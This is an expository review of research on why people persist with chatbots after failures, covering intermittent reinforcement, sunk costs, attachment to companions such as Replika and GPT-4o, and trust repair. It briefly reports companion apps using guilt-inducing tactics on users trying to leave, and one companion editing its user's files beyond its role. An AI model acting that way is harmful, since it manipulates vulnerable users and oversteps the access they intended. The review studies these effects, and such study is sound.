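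*Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O’Malley and Tunney, 2016) tested the effect with 122 people and a simulated slot machine. On each turn, participants could bet 3 pence or skip. The machine paid out on 30% of turns for some people and 70% for others. Once a participant had won £10, the machine stopped paying without warning, and the researchers counted how many of the next 50 turns the person bet on.

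Once the machine stopped paying, people who were used to frequent wins gave up much sooner. The researchers' statistical models imply that people who had won 30% of the time gambled roughly 20 to 30 more times, compared with 6 to 10 for those who had won 70% of the time. People in the 30% groups also lasted longer if they had to wait ten seconds between turns instead of three. While the machine was still paying, however, people who won more often also gambled more often.

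With the payouts that James and colleagues used, reaching £10 would take about 250 gambles at a 30% win rate but only about 75 at 70%. The more persistent group had therefore also been playing for much longer, which may have contributed to its persistence.

### Failing to notice that the rewards have stopped

One explanation of the effect is that someone who is used to failures can't easily tell when the rewards have ended. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes this account, in which occasional reward makes the period with rewards look much like the period without them. If a chatbot normally succeeds on a share *s* of prompts, and each attempt is independent, then

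chance of *n* failures in a row = (1 − *s*)ⁿ

At a success rate of 50%, four failures in a row happen by chance about 6% of the time, and five about 3%. At 90%, two in a row happen 1% of the time. The table shows how many consecutive failures it takes for the chance to drop below 5%, a common but arbitrary cutoff.

| Usual success rate | Failures in a row needed | Chance of that many |
|---|---|---|
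| 10% | 29 | 4.7% |
| 30% | 9 | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5 | 3.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.7% |
| 90% | 2 | 1.0% |

By this rule, nine losses should have been enough warning for slot machine players used to winning 30% of the time, and three for those used to winning 70%. Both groups kept playing well past those points, but the first group lasted about three times as long as the second, much as the rule predicts.

If the same thing happens with chatbots, people should give up sooner on a reliable chatbot that starts failing than on an erratic one. The Beta model of trust instead predicts that trust in the reliable one will stay higher. Suppose one user's running totals of good and bad experience are 90 and 10, and another's are 50 and 50. After five failures that each add 3 to the bad total, trust is 0.78 for the first user and 0.43 for the second. The Beta model averages over the whole history, so it doesn't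 account for the possibility that the chatbot has changed or been given a task it can't do.

No chatbot experiment seems to have tested these predictions against each other. Jones and colleagues found that people who got feedback relied less on an advisor that had been right half the time than on one that had always been right, which seems to conflict with the idea that unpredictable success is especially compelling. But they did not test how long people would keep relying on each advisor if it then failed repeatedly, and the slot machine players had also preferred the more generous machine until it stopped paying.

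There are other reasons to be careful about applying these findings to chatbots. Occasional reward usually means fewer rewards per minute, and *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* reports two experiments that controlled for this and found no partial reinforcement effect in mice. The experiments in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* and several earlier ones found no effect of near misses, such as two matching symbols out of three, on persistence, despite the popular claim that they keep gamblers playing. A program that almost works is only loosely like a near miss, because it may need just one more correction, while a near miss reveals nothing about the next spin.

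### Is AI coding like gambling?

Thomas (2026) compares vibe coding to gambling at length in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means using AI to generate large amounts of complicated code, often without intending that anyone will read it. Thomas, who works at an AI company that uses AI every day, calls AI useful but argues that vibe coding can absorb people the way a slot machine does.

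Modern slot machines can make losses feel like wins. A gambler who bets 20 cents across many lines and gets 15 cents back has lost 5 cents, but the machine still plays celebratory noises. Thomas suggests that a screen full of new code can have the same effect. It looks like progress, and the programmer may not discover for weeks or months that the code has hidden bugs or is too complicated to change.

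Thomas's main example is Armin Ronacher, a well-known software developer, who wrote, "I spent two months excessively prompting the thing and wasting tokens." (Tokens are chunks of text, which companies count to measure and charge for a model's use.) Ronacher felt great about many of the tools he built in that time, then found he didn't use them or they didn't work as he had expected. Thomas also cites the METR trial, in which developers believed AI had made them faster although it had slowed them down.

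Ronacher describes only his own experience, and the slot machine is an analogy. The METR trial did not test whether unpredictable success or gambling-like absorption caused the developers' mistake.

Losses that feel like wins would also work differently from intermittent reinforcement. A programmer who counts bad code as a success thinks the chatbot nearly always succeeds. By the arithmetic above, that programmer should give up quickly once the failures become obvious. The programmer keeps going because feedback comes late, which is also why many other chatbot errors go unnoticed.

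The slot machine analogy is weakest on whether it makes sense to keep going. Slot machine players lose money on average and can't improve their odds through skill, whereas a coding assistant can save its users time on average, and they can improve its chances of success with a better prompt. Users may overestimate their control, as Thomas argues, but they do have some.

### What people who feel addicted describe

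Some people say outright that they can't stop using chatbots. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analyzed 334 posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit in which people described their own use as addictive. They identified three types:

| Type | What the person does | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | Becomes immersed in fictional worlds and characters | 125 |
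| Pseudosocial companion | Becomes attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner | 86 |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | Compulsively asks one question after another | 13 |

The other 110 entries did not fit clearly into a type. Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described being preoccupied with chatbots and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. Simply trying to break the habit, for instance by deleting the app, was helpful according to 13 entries and unhelpful according to 15.

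Shen and colleagues trace the problem to what they call the AI Genie phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. This is almost the opposite of intermittent reinforcement, because a person who can have any story they like at any hour is getting a reliable reward. They do cite earlier work that lists the unpredictability of chatbots' replies as a possibly addictive feature, and one person in the rabbit hole group blamed the variety of new responses. But varied replies can still satisfy every time, whereas in intermittent reinforcement the reward sometimes fails to come.

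These accounts help explain what compulsive use feels like, but because people chose to post them, they can't show how common it is. They also can't show whether a clinician would call it an addiction, and some researchers dispute whether that label fits. Most have little to do with persistence after an error, because the people in the two large groups wanted a story or a companion and got one from the chatbot.

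Neither Shen and colleagues nor Thomas varied how often the chatbot gave people what they wanted. No published experiment seems to have got people used to a chatbot with a set success rate, then made it fail every time and counted their prompts. The case for intermittent reinforcement currently rests on research on pigeons, rats and slot machines, and on many users' impression that prompting feels like playing a slot machine.

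### Effort already spent

The second explanation is the sunk-cost effect, the tendency of people to continue with something because they have already put money, time or effort into it. Since they can't recover what they have put in, their decision should depend only on how much more money, time or effort the work will take and what it is likely to achieve.

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) reports an early experiment on this kind of persistence. Business students played executives dividing research money between parts of a company. After bad results, students who had chosen the failing division themselves gave it more money than students who had inherited the choice. Staw thought they were trying to justify their original decision. A programmer who persuaded a team to adopt a coding assistant might feel a similar pressure to justify that choice.

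Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer published the best-known demonstration of the sunk cost effect in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They gave some buyers of a theatre season ticket an unexpected discount. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to more plays than those who had paid less for the same ticket. Arkes and Blumer also used imaginary scenarios, as did much of the later research.

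The evidence that past investment keeps people committed to a choice is much stronger for money than for mental effort. *Throwing good effort after bad* (2026), by Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, reviews mixed findings on mental effort. In a 2009 experiment by Cunha and Caldieraro, people imagined choosing a product and then learning of a slightly better one. They were more likely to keep their first choice if making it had taken more mental work. Otto's direct replications in 2010 did not find the effect.

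Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that effort matters more when someone has to decide whether to finish something. In the 2009 experiment, people got a product whichever option they chose, whereas someone who abandons a half-finished project gets nothing for the work. If this is right, past effort should do more to keep a person in an unfinished debugging session than to stop them from switching chatbots for their next task.

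The researchers tested decisions of this kind by offering a series of imaginary projects to 36 people in a laboratory and then to 89 online. Each project had a stated chance of success, from 40% to 60%, and participants believed that successful projects could earn them money. To invest in a project, they had to solve a demanding arithmetic problem in a few seconds. Some projects then required a second problem, which participants could attempt or decline. The researchers compared these second decisions with first decisions in which the difficulty of the problem and the odds of success were the same.

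People were much more willing to take on a problem if they had already solved one for the same project. The fitted results imply that a typical participant in the laboratory accepted the problem about 75% of the time with no earlier effort and 93% of the time after solving an easier one. Online, the figures were about 62% and 93%.

Part of this difference may have been sensible. When a project began, participants didn't know whether it would take one problem or two, and two-thirds of the projects were designed to take two. By the second problem, they could have learned from earlier projects that it was the last. They had less work left before a possible reward, so even someone who ignored past effort had more reason to accept. They also reached the second problem only if they had accepted the first, so they were more likely to feel like working when they got there.

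A fairer test compares people whose earlier work was harder with people whose earlier work was easier, since both groups were at the same stage. Overall, harder earlier work didn't make people more persistent. In both experiments, it made a difference only when the next problem was also hard. That could be a sunk-cost effect, but people who had just solved a hard problem may also have felt more confident about the next one. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they could not fully separate effort from time spent.

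Two other experiments make it less likely that people persist only to avoid waste. According to *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people who had invested effort were more likely to persist even when stopping wasted nothing. People also persisted more when a partner had made the effort, and when they thought the partner could see their decision. It is an open question whether anyone feels obliged to keep prompting because a chatbot has produced a long answer.

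### Sunk costs and switching costs

A long conversation can also give the user a good reason to stay with the same chatbot. Suppose someone has spent an hour explaining a project to a chatbot and expects to need another 15 minutes to finish. A different chatbot could finish in 10 minutes, but the user would first have to spend 20 minutes explaining the project again, so switching would take 30 minutes in total.

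The 20 minutes is a switching cost, while the hour already spent on the first chatbot is a sunk cost and doesn't appear in either total. If the user had kept a written description of the project that the second chatbot could read at once, switching would take 10 minutes and be the better choice, despite the same hour spent on the first. Someone who knows only that people with long conversations tend to stay can't tell which cost keeps them there.

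The user may also have learned something during the hour, such as which causes of a bug to rule out. That knowledge is a reason to expect the next attempt to go better, and the user can use much of it with another tool.

### Why failed conversations are longer

In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 25 college students used a browser extension over two weeks to submit 194 of their ChatGPT conversations and say how each had gone. ChatGPT had failed to do what the student wanted in about 23% of them. Students sent an average of 6.11 messages (median 4) in the failed conversations, compared with 3.12 (median 2) in the successful ones.

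A sunk-cost effect would produce this pattern, but the pattern would also appear without one. A successful conversation can end as soon as the chatbot gets the answer right, while a failed one lasts until the user gives up. If a user always stopped after six failed prompts, however much work had gone into them, and the chatbot had a 50% chance of success each time, failed conversations would contain six prompts and successful ones would average 1.9. That gap would be wider than the one among the students, even though past effort has no effect on this user.

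Hard tasks widen the gap further because they take more attempts and are more likely to fail. Coding conversations averaged 5.32 messages and failed 32% of the time, while requests for planning and advice averaged 2.81 messages and failed about 12% of the time. The students also chose which conversations to submit, and may have been more likely to remember a long struggle than a short one.

Some of the students' comments suggest they were thinking about the work ahead. After a long coding session, one student "felt like it was too much work to continue troubleshooting" and stopped. Long conversations didn't always fail. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, estimated that the chatbot was wrong about 10% of the time, and still rated the conversation 4 out of 5. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that long conversations are often a sign of difficulty, which is a safer interpretation than that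 the students were being stubborn.

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which 25 programmers had up to two hours to repair nine faulty programs. Ten could consult GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. Everyone could run a tool that checks mathematically whether a program meets its specification, so they could find out at once whether a fix had worked.

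Some of the ten programmers got caught in what the researchers call a hallucination loop. The model suggested a plausible but wrong fix, the tool rejected it, and the programmer asked the model again. These loops typically happened on the two hardest programs, which the model couldn't repair correctly. Clear feedback on every attempt protected the programmers from accepting a bad fix but did not always stop them from asking for another.

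Programmers sent an average of 3.6 prompts on tasks they failed to solve and 2.8 on those they solved, a small difference that the difficulty of the tasks could easily explain. Some of those who followed the model's suggestions most closely gave up on it, typically after two laborious and unsuccessful sessions, when a strong sunk-cost effect should have kept them going. Experience seems to have mattered more, since experienced programmers used 4.9 prompts on average and less experienced ones used 25. Huang and colleagues attribute this to experienced programmers' skill at picking out useful advice, but with only ten people in the group, a few individuals could have produced much of the difference.

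### What users say about their investment

*Motivational determinants of continuance usage intention for generative AI* (2025), a survey of 446 American ChatGPT users, comes closer to measuring past effort directly. It applies the investment model, which psychologists developed to explain why people stay in relationships. In this model, commitment grows with satisfaction and investment, and shrinks if the alternatives look good.

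Users who were more satisfied and felt they had invested more were more committed to ChatGPT, and more committed users were more likely to say they would keep using it. Their commitment was not significantly related to how good they thought the alternatives were.

These results fit a sunk-cost effect but don't establish one. In the investment model, an investment is something a person would lose by leaving. This can include switching costs, such as saved conversations and familiar ways of working, or a shared history that matters to the user, as it did for some people who had put effort into their relationship with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The survey also can't show which came first, since people who already like ChatGPT will probably put more into it. It measured what people intended to do in general, not what they did after ChatGPT had failed them.

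### Telling habit and sunk cost from reasonable hope

A sensible person can also send many prompts in a row. Suppose a chatbot can't do one task in ten at all, and has a 50% chance of success with each prompt on the rest. After five failures, the chance that the task is one of the impossible ones has risen from 10% to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 78%

The next prompt then has about an 11% chance of working. If sending and testing it takes one minute and success would save 30, it is still worth sending, because it saves 3.3 minutes on average. In this example the user should stop only after seven failures, so the programmer who typed a seventh prompt after six failed fixes may have been right.

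If each prompt had a 90% chance of success on the tasks the chatbot could do, the user should stop after three failures. A person who calculates perfectly will therefore persist longer with an erratic chatbot than with a reliable one, as the partial reinforcement effect predicts. Finding that pattern among chatbot users would not show that they were being irrational.

An experiment could separate these explanations by telling people the odds of success. Participants would first use a coding assistant on 20 small tasks, with an automatic test after each one. The researchers would randomly assign them an assistant that succeeded on 50% or 90% of the tasks. Everyone would then start one larger task. Half would spend 20 minutes writing a detailed description of it for the assistant, and the other half would get another participant's description, so that both groups had equally good descriptions.

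Before the larger task, the researchers would truthfully tell each participant either that every prompt had a 20% chance of success or that every prompt had a 2% chance, whatever had happened before. Each prompt would cost five cents and a success would pay a dollar. A prompt would therefore return an average of 20 cents at the higher odds and two cents at the lower, so it makes sense to keep prompting at 20%, however many prompts have failed, and not to start at 2%. Neither the earlier tasks nor the 20 minutes of writing should affect that decision.

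| Explanation | Who would keep prompting longer, given the same stated odds |
|---|---|
| Intermittent reinforcement beyond its effect on beliefs | People whose assistant had succeeded 50% of the time |
| Sunk cost | People who had written their own description |
| Reasonable hope alone | Neither group |

People might not believe the stated odds, or might trust their own description more than someone else's. The researchers could check by asking participants after every failure how likely they thought the next prompt was to work. They could also add a group that was told nothing about the odds, to test whether people keep prompting an erratic assistant mainly because it's hard to tell when to stop. If so, showing users how often the next attempt succeeds after several failures could shorten these sessions. People who continue because of the work they have already done would probably need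 different help, since they would continue even if they knew the odds.

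## How does emotional attachment affect the response to failure?

A person who uses a chatbot as a friend or partner may not mind much if it gets a date wrong. It hurts more when the chatbot forgets something they shared, turns cold overnight or says something cruel. In *A Life of Its Own* (2026), Feng, Xiao and Shen interviewed a woman whose companion sometimes failed to understand or remember her. She knew these were engineering problems and said "He himself isn't like that," but she still felt hurt.

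*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 283 people with mental health problems, whose bad experiences with companion chatbots included more dangerous failures, such as harmful content and the reinforcement of false beliefs.

There is good evidence that attached users grieve when a companion chatbot changes. There is much less evidence that attachment makes people keep using a chatbot that has failed them, and less still that it makes them believe its wrong answers.

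### Why an attached user might try to repair a failure

Attachment is a bond with someone a person relies on for safety and comfort. Psychologists first developed the theory to explain infants' bonds with their caregivers, then extended it to adults. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes four signs of attachment. The person wants to stay close to the other, feels distress when they are apart, turns to them for comfort, and draws enough security from the relationship to explore and pursue goals elsewhere. De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four, though the evidence for the last is the most tentative. Some users of the companion app Replika keep it open while they work or talk to it every night before bed.

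Attachment could change what a failure means to the user. A programmer can replace a poor coding assistant with any tool that does the job better, but someone attached to a particular companion chatbot wants that companion back and won't accept another in its place, even one with a perfect memory.

Attachment could also change whom the user blames. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analyzed posts from five Reddit communities about companions that had changed or disappeared, and found that users think of the companion as separate from the company and the technology behind it. A user who thinks this way can notice that the companion has turned cold and blame the company for damaging it, without thinking any worse of the companion.

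Users then seem to try to repair the companion partly because they think the change can be undone. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought the change was reversible got trapped in "fixing cycles". People who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure.

Users may also feel responsible for a companion that seems to need them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that companions could harm people by making them feel protective and by offering relationships with no natural end. These are hypotheses, but some apps do appeal to guilt. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas and two colleagues found that companions used at least one manipulative tactic, such as the line quoted in the article's title, in more than 37% of conversations in which users said they were leaving. De Freitas reports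 that such tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population, so guilt can prolong a conversation even among people who weren't chosen for being attached. However, this research did not test how people respond to a chatbot's mistakes.

### What happened when Replika changed

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's maker responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted back now replied, "let's change the subject". In late March the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

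*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examines the reaction to the update in 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Reddit communities about Replika.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts that mentioned mental health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |
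| Posts that mentioned a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |

People posted four times as often after the change, which explains much of the rise in the first two rows. But the share of posts that were negative also rose, from about 25% to 38%, and stayed high for nearly a month. That share did not rise at the same time of year in 2022 or after another Replika update.

The researchers used software to classify the posts by emotion, then read 100 of those it had labeled as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing it completely. Many of the apparently joyful posts were jokes, nostalgia or tips for getting around the new filter.

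De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users how they would feel if Replika, and other things such as a pet or a favorite brand, ceased to exist. On a scale from 0 to 100, expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. Users also expected to mourn Replika more than a favorite app, car, voice assistant or video game character, but they expected to be about as disappointed at losing the app or car as at losing Replika. They seem to have distinguished grief from annoyance at losing something useful.

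In another survey, 101 users said they felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. The researchers recruited them from Reddit communities about Replika, and 72% paid for monthly subscriptions. They felt no closer to colleagues and acquaintances than to apps and brands, so they may have been more solitary than most people. De Freitas reports that ChatGPT users in a similar study ranked their closeness to it below every human relationship.

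Two experiments tested whether a change in a companion causes these feelings, but both used imaginary updates. In the first, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in them. The mourning they expected to feel averaged 8 if nothing changed and 51 if the companion turned cold. The second figure fell to 39 if the company let people go back to the old version.

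In the second study, 302 users imagined improvements to their companion. Better language skills raised how much they expected to mourn from 14 to 21, while an update that let the companion love more than 600 other people at the same time raised it to 40. An attached user may therefore experience a technical improvement as a loss, which could make it hard for a company to fix a chatbot's errors without upsetting the people who like it most.

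### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

People can also grow attached to a general-purpose model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai analyzed 1,482 posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. The posts came from only 381 accounts.

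About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something close to one. About 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Some of these users had spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks, developing prompts and building ways of working around its output. Lai's counts give this breakdown:

| What the post expressed | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
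| Attachment only | 309 | 21% |
| Practical dependence only | 99 | 7% |
| Both | 93 | 6% |
| Neither | 981 | 66% |

Almost half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment, compared with about a quarter of the other posts. Dependence and attachment seem to go together, though longer posts have more room to mention both. One user wrote, "I used the 4o model as my partner in my creative business." For someone like that, losing the model means both grief and the effort of switching to another.

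Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* notes that OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as more reliable and less prone to hallucinations. People who demanded GPT-4o were therefore asking for the model that, by OpenAI's account, made more things up. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one wrote. But many users also found GPT-5 worse for their work, especially creative work.

De Freitas describes a comparison of Reddit posts about the two changes. Both changes caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness, showed more signs of poor mental health and more often described a total loss. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment figure were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back. This fits the idea that attachment intensifies the reaction, although people whose mental health was already poor may have been more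 likely to become attached.

OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly over the newer model's colder personality. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), Wu collected 61,846 posts from the protest campaign up to the end of March. These users valued what they had built up with GPT-4o over time and doubted that its replacements were good enough.

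The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October, according to QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that it would survive if OpenAI stopped running it. Software developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI planned to shut off the oldest on 23 October. A thread on OpenAI's community forum gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o itself shuts down for developers.

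Replika restored its old companions after seven weeks, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. A user who had seen either reversal had some reason to hope for another, so waiting for a lost companion to return was not necessarily denial. That hope has become harder to justify in the months since February.

### Repairing, restricting and giving up

Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women, aged 19 to 37, who were attached to AI companions and could repair them themselves. The women had built or modified their companions, which ran on general-purpose models, and had added features such as long-term memory, tools, and timers that woke the model while the user was away. Nine described their companions as romantic partners.

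Some users tried to fix what had gone wrong. The woman who felt hurt at being forgotten told her companion how she felt, then discussed with it how to change the design so it wouldn't happen again. She thought trust and closeness could generally recover. Another woman left several bugs unfixed. "It affects my mood a little, but it doesn't really affect the relationship," she said.

One companion chatbot altered files on its user's computer and broke its own messaging connection. Although the user was attached to it, she responded as a careful user of any software might, by changing its permissions so that it could read her files but not edit them.

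Others ran out of patience. One woman's companion kept choosing the wrong tools despite her corrections. She tried new prompts and gave it fewer tools, but eventually used Claude less and GPT more. "After it happened so many times, I no longer had that patience," she said. Another woman set her companion aside for a while after its personality seemed to change and she couldn't fix it, though she was also short of time.

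These women had a technical explanation for many of the failures, but it didn't determine how they felt about them. They also didn't trust their companions with everything. One let hers act freely in most matters but required it to ask before spending money. The sample was small, and Feng and colleagues recruited only people who had sustained a relationship with a companion, so anyone who had given up after the first serious failure was unlikely to take part.

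### Teenagers who depend on companions

Teenagers may find it harder to step back from a chatbot. The largest recent study of them, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. A language model picked out posts that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17, then extracted quotations from them. The final collection held 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

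Users said companions comforted them and helped them explore who they were or rehearse relationships. They also described emotional dependence, less time with other people and trouble at school. Some companions drifted into romantic or sexual roles that the user didn't want. Users felt guilt, obligation or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial.

The study can't show how common these problems are, because Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, and told the model to prioritize passages about dependence and difficulty stopping. They also inferred the writers' ages from the text. In a check of 1,000 posts, the model was right about 95% of the time when it labeled a post as teenage, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have found.

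If people who know a companion is artificial still feel guilty about leaving it, reminding them of this may not help much. But the quotations provide much more evidence of guilt over leaving than of belief in false answers.

### Does attachment make people stay, or believe?

Researchers would need to compare more and less attached users after the same failure to show that attachment makes people keep relying on a chatbot. But most of the available evidence comes from posts by people who cared enough to write. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), for example, analyzes the 1,506 top-ranked posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. People who had lost interest in their chatbot had little reason to post there, and the ranking favored the posts members liked best.

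Survivorship bias can also make attachment appear to keep people using a chatbot after it fails. Suppose that attachment grows with time but has no effect on whether people stay. People who happened to leave after an early failure would never become strongly attached, while those who happened to stay would. A survey would then find that the most attached users had put up with the most failures.

Distress is weak evidence of reliance, since someone can grieve for GPT-4o without having believed its false answers. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* argues that distress may be both an expected response to a company suddenly withdrawing a support service and a consumer protection issue. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, concludes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on companion chatbots as a clinical disorder.

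Attachment can even make people leave a chatbot. The Replika users who posted about refunds were responding to a change that a less attached person might have ignored, though wanting a refund doesn't prove they left. One GPT-4o supporter wrote, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini." When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, some users tried to recreate their companions on another service, according to research by Jaime Banks that Lai describes.

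A similar split appeared in China in July 2026, when at least two major platforms removed user-made companions on the day new rules against encouraging emotional dependence took effect. Jiang (2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*, reports that some users exported huge chat histories and tried to rebuild their companions on their own computers. Others thought a rebuilt companion would not be the same and said goodbye. Some users were therefore loyal to a personality and would leave the platform, or even the underlying model, to keep it. In subscription cancellation records, they would look the same as people who had given up.

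The evidence that attachment makes people believe wrong answers is even weaker. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people agreed more often with a warm chatbot's wrong answers, but they had only just started using it, so a friendly tone may persuade people who have no attachment to the chatbot.

De Freitas's review covers several randomized and longer-term studies of companion chatbots, including a four-week trial and a survey that followed people for 12 months. The results it discusses concern loneliness, wellbeing and socializing, and don't show whether attached users accept more false answers. De Freitas predicts that experimentally increasing users' attachment would make the chatbots' guilt-inducing tactics more effective, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

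Researchers could directly test how attachment affects people's response to errors by using the methods De Freitas suggests for increasing attachment. They would randomly assign people to spend a month with a chatbot that learned about them and shared things about itself, or with an equally accurate one that did neither. Both chatbots would then make the same mistakes, and participants would learn of each one. The researchers would record who came back, who accepted the next wrong answer, and who checked it. They would also need to measure how useful people found each chatbot, because one that remembers its user may be worth keeping for practical reasons.

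The effect of attachment could depend on the kind of failure. A person who talks to a companion chatbot every day may quickly notice a change in its tone, as some of Feng and colleagues' interviewees did, but that familiarity doesn't obviously help them spot a false claim about a medicine. If the chatbot makes the claim in its usual affectionate voice, the user may have less reason to suspect it than if the tone had suddenly changed.

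### When a companion is worth keeping

A companion chatbot can still be good company when it gets facts wrong. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard seemed to explain the benefit better than the quality of the conversation did. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

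Jiang describes a restaurant owner in Shandong who often worked until nearly one in the morning and then told her chatbot companion that she had finally finished. She was ashamed of her chapped hands, and the chatbot responded with sympathy and a short list of ways to care for them. A useless tip would have done her very little harm, so checking the list would have been a waste of time. Relying on its advice without checking would be much riskier if she asked about drug doses or a loan for the restaurant.

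Comfort from a chatbot isn't necessarily good for people in the long run. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes a study that raises this concern, though the effects depended heavily on context. In the community that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, many people reported that their lives were better overall and few reported harm, but that community is built around relationships with AI companions.

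Users have the least reason to keep a companion app when it fails to support them. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives, but also cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm. A user can forgive a companion for getting a date wrong because the date has little to do with why they talk to it. A bad reply during a crisis fails to give them the support they came for, and they may be in no state to recognize that the reply is bad.

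## What happens to trust when a chatbot apologises or explains its error?

Chatbots often apologise for a wrong answer as soon as the user objects. An apology is one form of trust repair, which is any attempt to restore trust after a failure, including explanations, denials and promises. In experiments, people usually regain some of the trust they lost when a machine failed, even without an apology, and what the machine says makes only a modest difference. Whether this recovery is good for the user depends on how reliable the chatbot is, and an apology does not make it more reliable.

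### How people repair trust with each other

Between people, the best response depends on whether the failure was one of competence (a lack of skill or knowledge) or integrity (a lack of honesty or principle). In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant. Her references had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

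Apologising generally worked better than denial when she was accused of ignorance, and denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. This pattern held for how honest the students thought she was, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but not for how competent they thought she was. Kim and colleagues argue that people see a single mistake as weak evidence of incompetence, because skilled people sometimes perform badly, but see a single dishonest act as strong evidence of a dishonest character. Admitting to a mistake therefore damages trust much less than admitting to fraud.

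In a second study, 444 students also learned whether an official investigation had found her guilty. A denial that turned out to be false generally reduced trust in her more than an apology would have. But when the offence was dishonesty, lying about it did her almost no further harm on most measures. Neither response seems to have restored trust completely.

If a chatbot invents a court case, a user who thinks it lacked the right information may accept its apology, while a user who thinks it lied may treat the same apology as a confession. The accountant's tax return was the same in both versions of the story, so people's view of the cause was enough to change which response worked.

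### Can a well-handled failure be better than none?

Marketing researchers have made the more optimistic claim that a customer whose problem a company handles very well ends up happier than one who never had a problem. They call this the service recovery paradox. Hart, Heskett and Sasser wrote in 1990 that a good recovery can create "more goodwill than if things had gone smoothly in the first place".

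*Service Recovery Paradox* (De Matos, Henrique and Rossi, 2007) combined the results of earlier tests in hotels, restaurants and other businesses. Across 18 samples with 7,502 people, the correlation between an excellent recovery after a service failure and higher satisfaction was 0.125, which explains less than 2% of the variation in satisfaction. The effect was large in hotels (0.50, from only four samples) and close to zero elsewhere. Customers were no more likely to say they would buy again or recommend the company.

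Chatbots seem poorly placed to benefit from the paradox. De Matos and colleagues review evidence that it is more likely when a failure is minor, has not happened before and seems unlikely to recur, but users have good reason to expect more hallucinations. A chatbot can also usually offer only words and another attempt, rather than compensation such as a free night at a hotel.

### Do repairs work when a machine fails?

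Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, tested three remedies at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, the third of which was wrong. Each participant got confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control.

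Trust fell at once and then recovered along a logarithmic curve, with no difference between the remedies. If *n* is the number of right answers since the error, a curve of this kind has the form

trust = *a* + *b* × ln(*n*)

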